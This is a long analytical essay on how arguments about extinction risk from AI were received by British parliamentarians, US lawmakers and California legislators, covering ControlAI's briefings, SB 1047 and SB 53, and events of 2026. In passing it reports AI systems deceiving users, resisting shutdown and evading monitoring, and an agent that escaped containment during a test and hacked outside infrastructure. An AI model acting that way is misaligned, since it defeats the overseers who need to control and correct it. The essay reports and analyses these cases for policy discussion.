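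Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the unelected House of Lords (peers) 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent. ControlAI asked them to sign a public statement that mentions extinction. About a third of the first 70 or so signed, and by February 2026 the statement had more than 100 supporters.

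García Martínez wrote these accounts of her own campaign partly to encourage others to copy it. They are still useful because she wanted to know what went wrong in a meeting as well as what went right. Parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that an idea is stupid, so she discounted their compliments and looked for actions, such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague. She estimated that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using ChatGPT for simple tasks.

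### What members took for granted

One parliamentarian, on hearing about the risks, replied that if a company were building an unacceptably dangerous AI system, its board would stop it, since that is what boards are for. This is an objection to P4, Carlsmith's premise that some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, because it grants that a system could be dangerous but assumes the company would never release it. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, and reports that most people quickly see that they don't. That shows that a board can fail, but to show that it probably would, a speaker also needs something like P2, the premise about incentives to deploy, because directors face those incentives too.

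Other people assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, meaning to deceive its developers in pursuit of its own goals. García Martínez answers that it only has to work out, correctly, that the strategy its developer intended is not the best one for its long-term goals. This answer supplies the warrant missing from "it has a goal, so it will resist shutdown", but it assumes that the system has long-term goals, which many of Field's respondents doubted.

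A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She found this view fairly common. For these listeners the argument fails at P1, and discussing goals or scheming won't help until they think AI could become powerful. García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better sense of what is coming than any polished pitch.

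In her later account, García Martínez adds that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive users or resist shutdown, no engineer has programmed them to. They had presumably been thinking of ordinary software, which follows written instructions. If bad behaviour comes from a line of code, an engineer can find the line and delete it, and P3, the claim that safe systems are much harder to build, sounds absurd. ControlAI answers with the slogan "AI is grown, not built". Developers feed data to a network that learns from the patterns in it, and inspecting the trained network reveals little about how it works.

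In a meeting, the speaker can ask which of these assumptions a listener holds, while someone writing a leaflet would have had to guess. García Martínez, who quotes Yudkowsky on inferential distance, advises colleagues who hear "That won't happen" to find out what belief lies behind it. Her examples do not show how common each belief was, though, and the remark about boards came from one person.

### The names on the 2023 statement

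García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the listener will ask "How so?" and an unknown campaigner will then have to prove it. García Martínez instead says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk to be a global priority, and shows the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Parliamentarians scan the page, and some remark that even Bill Gates is on it.

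Citing the list of signatories replaces P1 to P6 with one premise, that the signatories are sincere and well placed to judge. It also shifts the burden of proof, since anyone who dismisses the danger must explain why so many eminent people are wrong. García Martínez uses the list to get people to listen and then explains how AI systems are made, but the list is the easiest part to remember.

A sceptic can first question whether the warnings are sincere. Some parliamentarians told ControlAI that technology executives were exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. García Martínez considers this a fair concern, but replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. Those are good reasons to think the warnings are honest.

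Expert endorsements are weaker reasons to think the warnings are right. Being able to build a neural network does not make someone good at predicting its effects on the world, and the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament have so far been no more accurate than the superforecasters. A list of people who agree also doesn't show how many disagree. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Because the 2023 statement gives no reasons, its signatories may have been worried about different things, such as engineered pandemics or a system that escapes human control.

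Appeals to authority are easy to repeat to other audiences. García Martínez tells campaigners not to make arguments that others can't repeat, and peers repeated an appeal of this kind in two debates in January 2026. On 8 January, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record, Lord Goldsmith quoted the 2023 statement and named Altman and Hinton among its signatories. Baroness Cass said, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried".

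Some details changed before they reached Parliament. Amodei had said in a podcast that "maybe" his industry understood 3 percent of how AI systems work. In the debate of 29 January, as republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Clement-Jones described him as admitting that "we understand only 3%". Lord Strasburger said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but only 48 percent did. These errors are small, but a speaker who has only the experts' conclusions cannot notice a larger one.

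### Bridges, medicines and aircraft

ControlAI's other short argument is a comparison with industries that already have to prove their products safe. García Martínez sets it out as a syllogism:

- AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
- High-risk sectors are subject to strict safety standards.
- Therefore AI should also be subject to strict safety standards.

The campaigner asks why AI should be treated differently from other technologies. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, drug companies have to test a medicine in several phases before selling it, and regulators have to certify an aircraft before it carries passengers.

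Nobody thinks a bridge has goals, so a listener can accept this argument while finding P4 ridiculous. It also makes the burden of proof explicit, whereas Holly Elmore, in McLean's interviews, simply expected developers to bear it. Most of the British public seems to agree with her. In ControlAI's polling with YouGov, 87 percent supported requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

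García Martínez points out that an opponent must either call the existing standards excessive or deny that AI resembles the other sectors. The resemblance is easier to attack, because the syllogism assumes that AI is high-risk, which sceptics dispute. Strasburger told the Lords that even a 1 percent risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. But people can estimate the risk of flying from millions of flights, whereas estimates of extinction risk are opinions about machines that do not yet exist.

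A sceptic can also ask what a developer would have to prove. An aircraft has one main job, and a bridge has a maximum load. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that frontier AI, unlike conventional tools, can serve many purposes. That makes it harder to write a test that a safe system would pass and a dangerous one would fail. The committee still lists safety evidence before release and independent checks on developers' claims among the gaps in regulation.

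The syllogism supports safety standards, but ControlAI's campaign site, *Superintelligent AI*, now calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. To get from standards to a ban, García Martínez adds that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably. This is an extreme version of P3, and a listener who asks for the reasons behind it will need to hear the long argument from the start.

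Several peers preferred to compare AI with human embryo research. In the 1980s a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the 8 January debate, Baroness Harding asked the government to consider something similar for AI. The precedent is a good answer to anyone who thinks it is too early to act, and people can accept it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. But Britain could enforce the 14-day rule in its own laboratories, whereas Viscount Camrose said in the same debate that national approaches alone would not work for AI.

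### What the signatures show

ControlAI's statement first cites Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads who have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Finally, it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the government had already promised.

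The sentence about extinction would be true even if the risk were zero, because it only reports what other people have said. Someone who worries that a hostile state will misuse AI could agree with the sentence about security, and someone who merely thinks governments should keep their promises could agree with the last one. A signature therefore doesn't show that the signatory accepts P3, P4 or P5, or has even heard them.

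It does show that parliamentarians will put their names to a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez recalls that when ControlAI first showed the statement to MPs and staffers, they all said nobody would sign it. Some people soften the argument because they expect lawmakers to recoil from that word, and the signatures are evidence against that expectation.

The effect of the briefings themselves is harder to judge, because the parliamentarians had chosen to accept a meeting and ControlAI had no comparison group of similar members who received the statement without a briefing. It could have created one by randomly choosing which members to ask to sign before the briefing and which to ask afterwards.

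An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author allows a rough check. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. They counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign before their meeting signed. Applied to 160 meetings, that rate gives about 78 signatures. Unless many meetings included several politicians, about 45 of the 125 signed without a briefing or before it began, so the explanation of how AI systems are grown was not what persuaded them.

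Trust in colleagues probably accounts for some of those signatures. García Martínez found the first few supporters the hardest to win, because they had nobody to follow and taking a public position felt riskier. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which they began introducing other members and each new signature took less effort. An MP with a handful of staff can reasonably rely on a colleague who has looked into a subject, but if that colleague relied on the 2023 list, both signatures rest on the same evidence.

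García Martínez thinks that sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development made parliamentarians more receptive during the campaign. Either could help explain why the share who signed after a meeting rose from about a third to nearly half.

The assessment compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for how quickly it recruited parliamentarians. The ranking depends on who is counted. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI's 125 supporters included 32 members of the devolved legislatures and 93 from Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so it had fewer than 50 MPs after 16 months. However, lgonza and the co-author point out that the People's Pledge had a familiar cause and a sympathetic press, whereas ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament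 and a subject that few people there had heard of. Its roughly three parliamentary staff were clearly effective recruiters, but recruitment figures don't measure how well the recruits understood the argument.

### What the Lords disputed, and how ministers replied

The January debates are better evidence on that point because peers had to give reasons. But Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate on 8 January, thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing his speech, so the speeches are not an independent measure of what peers believed.

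Strasburger came closest to the full argument. In Parallel Parliament's record of 29 January, he described a system that learns that resources, influence and protection from shutdown would help it achieve its long-term goals. This is instrumental convergence, though he didn't use the term. But he defined misaligned systems as ones whose goals "have been changed", which suggests that a safe system was later corrupted. P3 is about developers who fail to give a system the right goals from the start. Fairfax had told the Lords that superintelligent machines would not let people pull the plug, and recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI stops people from shutting it down. The film makes the claim vivid but gives no reason to believe it. Because its AI is a humanlike robot, the film may also encourage the idea that only a conscious machine could scheme.

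On 29 January, several speakers discussing an international moratorium on superintelligence accepted that the technology was dangerous but rejected a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States under President Trump would obstruct it. Lord Markham called a risk of around 10 percent "pretty significant", but was more afraid that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first while Britain and its allies held back.

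Markham's reasoning depends on his belief that superintelligence is much easier to build in secret than a nuclear weapon. Three weeks earlier, Goldsmith had argued nearly the opposite, saying that advanced AI requires scarce chip-making machines and massive data centres, which governments could monitor. Whether a ban could work depends largely on which of them is right. Two peers could agree on all six of Carlsmith's premises and still vote differently because they disagree about this.

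Others doubted earlier steps in the argument. Baroness Bennett saw a great deal of hype about AGI. Lord Tarassenko placed general AI on the lowest of five levels, with superintelligence at the top, and thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Baroness Kidron argued, in terms Gebru and colleagues might recognise, that people would lose control of AI because they had designed systems for which no one was responsible, not because the systems had suddenly become clever.

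Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a written answer from December 2025 in which the minister Baroness Lloyd said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". A month later, in a reply printed in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government noted continuing debate about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it. It preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators such as those for medicines and data protection.

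That policy makes sense if the danger comes from how people use AI, but under P4 it comes from what the system itself does, perhaps before anyone has used it in a hospital or a bank. Clement-Jones made this objection on 29 January, arguing that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. Three weeks earlier Lord Leong, for the government, had told him that ministers were still working out at which level to regulate.

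Ministers also had at least 530 meetings about AI with the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI, according to a count by lgonza and a co-author. They note that such meetings are a normal part of a minister's job and do not prove undue influence.

The government's language changed over the following months. In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The next day the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers backed it in a letter that ControlAI published, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want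 a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself in ways people might be unable to control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes this judgement to his conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI laboratories. Two of those leaders, Amodei and Hassabis, are on the list that García Martínez had been showing backbenchers. Burnham called for an international agreement on four guardrails, which did not include a ban on superintelligence. They included requirements that AI "does what we want" and that people can step in when it goes wrong.

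## American lawmakers: how much proof, and whose interest?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Its chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare.

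The remark was about humanity's survival, but Blumenthal seems to have replaced that unfamiliar danger with the worst one he already believed in, job losses. Altman didn't correct him and talked about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had yet to say what was. Altman then answered that the industry might cause significant harm to the world. He proposed licences for the most capable models and tests of whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control, but he did not explain why a model would do that, as he could have by describing instrumental convergence.

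Two other senators at the hearing made remarks that sound different now. John Kennedy, a Republican, supposed that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, a fear about people rather than the machines themselves. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, found it remarkable that large companies were pleading for regulation, which he could not recall any doing before in the Senate. In 2026 other politicians would find it suspicious.

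### A law against harm nobody had seen

California's legislature had to decide in 2024 how much proof a government needs before it acts. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, which few if any models then did. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire independent auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

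Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or it might act with little human oversight and do something that would be a crime if a person did it. The second case is close to P4, Carlsmith's premise about deployed systems that seek power, but the bill did not require the model to seek power, and its damage threshold was $500 million rather than his $1 trillion.

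Supporters argued that the state had to act before any such harm occurred. A court can make a company compensate the victims of an ordinary accident, but no company could compensate a city for an engineered plague. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Wiener added that the largest developers had already promised to test for these dangers, so the bill mostly required them to keep that promise.

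Critics replied that the dangers were speculative. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought it regulated the wrong thing. Ng said that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody can say whether the motor is safe without knowing which. But his comparison assumes a person decides what the motor does. Under P4 the system makes some of those decisions, so a listener who accepts the analogy has already set that premise aside.

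While considering the bill, the legislature lowered the burden of proof on developers. Early versions required them to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, and the final version required only "reasonable care". Anthropic objected to penalties for companies whose models had not yet hurt anyone, and persuaded Wiener to narrow them. It then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill.

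Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, but he objected to this particular bill. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give people a "false sense of security" about smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He insisted that any solution be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

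These reasons support different changes to the bill. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, a legislature should cover more of them, but the complaint about low-risk uses calls for covering less. The demand for empirical analysis is harder to answer because Newsom did not say what finding would have been enough, so someone who believed P3 and P4 on theoretical grounds could not tell from the veto message what evidence to collect.

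### How much evidence is enough?

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that lawmakers should base AI rules on a scientific understanding of the risks, and that this understanding was still inadequate. They wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine or a library. They also wanted developers to disclose more, and researchers to monitor harms after release. Policymakers could then agree in advance which measures should follow if particular evidence appeared. The group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, and Dawn Song, who later signed the 2026 appeal by AI company employees.

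Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence is not neutral. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s also called for more research before regulation, and benefited from the delay. Evidence about AI is especially likely to be lopsided because AI companies control access to their systems and decide much of what gets studied. Harms that are diffuse or have never happened also attract less research than harms that are easy to measure. A legislature that waits for proof will therefore tend to keep neglecting the same kinds of danger.

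The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguished rules that limit what a developer may do from rules about process, such as registering a model, documenting it and reporting accidents. Process rules require less evidence to justify, and they produce the evidence that stricter rules would need. Bommasani and colleagues wanted much the same information. The two groups still disagree about how a legislature should treat a danger in the years before that information is available.

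A simple calculation shows why people disagree about this. Suppose a rule costs C a year, a catastrophe would cost L, its probability in a given year is p, and the rule would prevent a fraction r of such catastrophes. On average the rule pays for itself if:

p × r × L > C

If the rule costs $100 million, prevents one catastrophe in ten, and the catastrophe would cost Carlsmith's trillion dollars, the rule is worth having once p exceeds 0.1 percent. On this view, it makes no sense to demand proof that the catastrophe is likely, because a loss that large justifies action even at a low probability. Critics of longtermist arithmetic would object here too that nobody has measured p or r, and that a large enough L would justify almost any rule. The same dispute divided the forecasters, but a legislator can't stop at recording a low probability, because voting against the rule is also a decision.

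California's next law followed the approach the researchers agreed on. After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a group on frontier AI, and in 2025 it recommended transparency, accident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes |
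| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | Every year | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to do what they say, but not to convince anyone that a model is safe. Developers must also report certain incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is a version of the most speculative step in the AI risk argument. California's legislators could include it without agreeing on how likely it was, because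 the law only requires developers to report it if it happens.

California lawmakers have since gone further. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Newsom signed one law under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither law includes the shutdown requirement of SB 1047.

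### The agent that got out

Members of Congress had meanwhile become more familiar with the argument. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in June 2025, two years after Blumenthal's, at which Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of its own systems. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether the country might be engineering its own destruction. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account from Rep. Dave Min's office, Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, didn't think AI was going to kill anyone in the room but still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

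These members could state the danger but had little evidence to cite until 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped containment during a security test. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the agent triggered a hack that compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share code.

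Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". It would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Another bipartisan group proposed mandatory security audits. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

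The incident met lawmakers' demand for evidence better than any report could have. Blumenthal, who in 2023 had thought the danger was unemployment, wrote in a letter with the Republican Josh Hawley that such hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. In the letter, which Solender (2026) quotes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they asked congressional leaders to hold a vote on a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI.

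However, the doubts they mentioned were about whether agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure", and people can worry about that without accepting P5. The agent was also in a test, whereas P4 concerns deployed systems. LaCasse reports that Hawley also called OpenAI's conduct in the incident "reckless" and sent Altman 16 questions. Congress is used to dealing with careless companies, and a senator can investigate one without having a view about what the agent was pursuing.

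### A resignation and a week of alarm

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He had worked there for four months and gave up his shares, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). He warned that AI's developers themselves believed the technology might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed his account, and Marks wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years.

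They wrote almost nothing about P1 to P6 in their posts. Coxon reported that informed people were afraid, and those people confirmed it. ControlAI had made the same appeal to authority in its British briefings, but now the authorities were speaking for themselves, and one of them had given up money to do it.

Within three days it had led dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, to call for urgent action. The Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Greg Landsman, a Democrat, thought the problem was far simpler than the national debt, because "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated".

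Industry leaders seemed to prove Landsman right on 12 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But House leaders had planned only four more days of business before the November elections.

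Some members were unmoved by the warnings. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong. The lawmaker said people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker also supported a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" to have their own staff learn the subject in depth.

Discounting extreme predictions makes some sense, because members of Congress hear many predictions of disaster and most turn out wrong. The rule saves time and is usually right, but it means lawmakers hold the size of a claim against the speaker before they consider the reasons for it. A campaigner with a good argument for P3 would have trouble getting it heard, because the lawmaker would stop listening on hearing the conclusion and wouldn't plan to have anyone examine the premises.

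### "Hoax"

President Trump went further on Monday 14 September. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and described a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology, in posts quoted by Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail.

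In the post that Solender links to, Trump also asked when, in the history of business, anyone had seen the leaders of an industry call for regulation that would bankrupt them if the government strongly enforced it. He and Landsman both started from the fact that the companies were asking for rules, but Landsman took it as a reason to go ahead with them, while Trump took it as a sign that something was wrong. Neither inference requires a view on whether AI systems will seek power.

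Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, defended the president by narrowing his claim. The election was 49 days away, Johnson said, and "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years, okay? That's a hoax." Hubinger had put the chance of everyone dying at more than 10 percent, not called it certain. A person can be confident of surviving the decade and still think that figure is about right.

Many Republicans would not use the word. More than a dozen told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, and Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) summarises what they said. Thom Tillis told people to look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Kevin Cramer called Trump's position the least popular in America, which gives politicians a reason to avoid it but doesn't show that it is false. Kennedy spoke of "the Terminator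 risk", by which he meant that AI systems might come to resemble an independent species that did not reflect human values and no longer worked for people. In 2023 he had feared that people would turn AI on humanity, but now he was describing misalignment, in which AI systems have goals of their own, about as well as a layman can in a sentence.

A Republican who worried only about hacking or jobs could also have told MS NOW that the risk is not a hoax, so the count does not show how many had accepted the argument Coxon's colleagues believed.

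### Why would anyone build it?

The reporter Matt Laslo found other Republicans who doubted the messengers. In his Raw Story article *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". Rent-seeking means using political influence to get money or protection a company could not earn in the market. Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell.

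Both men were concerned about the danger. Budd wanted the companies to focus their engineers on safety. Cruz was negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that month, LaCasse reports. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that he had also pointed on television to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks." Cruz could believe both that AI might cause a catastrophe and that its makers were exploiting the fear of one.

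Rick Scott, a Republican senator and former governor of Florida, told Laslo that when companies had asked him for regulation as governor, it meant they didn't want competition. He added that people with families "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill" them.

Taken with his first remark, this reads as an argument about sincerity:

1. People who believed that a product might kill their families would not build it.
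2. AI developers have families, and they are building AI.
3. Therefore they do not believe that AI might kill their families.
4. They must have another reason for warning about it, and keeping out competitors is a likely one.

Claim 3 follows from claims 1 and 2, and many people unfamiliar with lobbying would find the argument persuasive. Anyone who rejects it has to deny the claim about what sincere people would do.

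Developers deny this, usually answering that AI will arrive whether or not they help, so a worried person may do more good by taking part. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent if she stays out of the industry and 10 percent if she joins and makes it more careful. She then has a reason to join even if she fears for her children. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice, arguing that the chance of disaster depends on the choices of those who build and govern the technology.

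This answer assumes P2, the claim that there are strong incentives to build and deploy dangerous systems. People in AI safety rarely bother to defend P2 among themselves, but Scott evidently didn't share it. If P2 is true, frightened people will go on building because each fears what happens if somebody else gets there first. The AI risk argument therefore predicts the behaviour that Scott took as proof of insincerity.

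The answer also has an obvious weakness, since every company can give it. If five laboratories each join the race to make it safer than the other four would, together they create the race that each uses as its excuse. The figures of 12 and 10 percent also come from someone whose salary depends on the difference between them. And when Scott said "shouldn't", he may have meant only that it is wrong to build such a thing. In that case he and Coxon agree, and his remark is an argument for stopping rather than for ignoring the warning.

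The charge of insincerity fits Coxon poorly. He concluded that the work was dangerous, quit and lost money, as a sincere person would under Scott's first premise. His resignation is good evidence that he believed the work was dangerous, but not that he was right.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's adviser on AI, had been making a more developed version of the charge for a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is what happens when companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. According to The Decoder, the quarrel seems to have concerned Anthropic's support for SB 53, and the company's co-founder Jack Clark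 found the attack "perplexing".

The charge does not require anyone to be lying, because a rule proposed in good faith could still leave large companies with fewer rivals. In March 2026 Sacks allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). His economic reasoning holds either way. Complying with a rule costs a large company and a small one roughly the same. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01 percent of it, while a startup with $10 million spends half.

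Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. In a post that Kahn describes, Amodei pointed to exemptions for companies below a certain revenue or training budget. SB 53 fits his description, since its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

However, exempting small developers runs into the objection Newsom made in 2024, that the law may miss a small model that is just as dangerous as a large one. Covering them would expose the bill to Sacks's argument about startups, so Wiener could not have written a bill that satisfied both men.

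The companies' record fits badly with the charge that they see safety laws mainly as a weapon against competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though each could easily have afforded to comply and most of their smaller rivals would have been exempt. A defender of Sacks could say that the companies prefer rules they write themselves, and OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives this some support. OpenAI favoured Senate talks that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

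Berkowitz reports that on the night of 12 September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a better test of sincerity than most, because slowing down alone costs a company money and does nothing to hold back its rivals. But failing it would not have shown much, because a company that sincerely feared the race could still stay in it, for the reasons in P2. Amodei had also written that American companies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

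Anthropic had slowed down a little by the end of November, pushing back its schedule for releasing new frontier models and delaying the first stage of training its next one by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Sacks repeated the charge anyway. He could reasonably think six weeks was too short a delay to prove anything, though he had not said beforehand how long a delay would be enough.

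### The same distrust, opposite laws

People who distrust the AI companies can disagree about what legislators should do about them. Cruz and Sacks concluded that Congress should be wary of the rules the companies wanted. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, distrusted the companies at least as much but concluded the opposite. "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," he told Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and argued that this was a reason to give him less power, since an industry should not police itself. Khanna and Karpf see the speaker's interest as part of the danger, much as the AI ethics researchers who answered the pause letter do.

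By October the companies were losing the goodwill they had. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, told Curi that it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with everyday Americans. Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Several officials were angry that Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September, where the laboratories signed a voluntary safety accord, without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published an account the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

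Those incidents were evidence about AI systems, of the kind that SB 53 requires companies to report and that Newsom had said was lacking in his veto message. But officials in Washington treated them as evidence about Anthropic. An official who concludes that a company conceals its accidents has good reason to doubt its later statements, including its warnings that its models are dangerous, even though an accident the company was slow to admit is one of the better reasons to believe those warnings.

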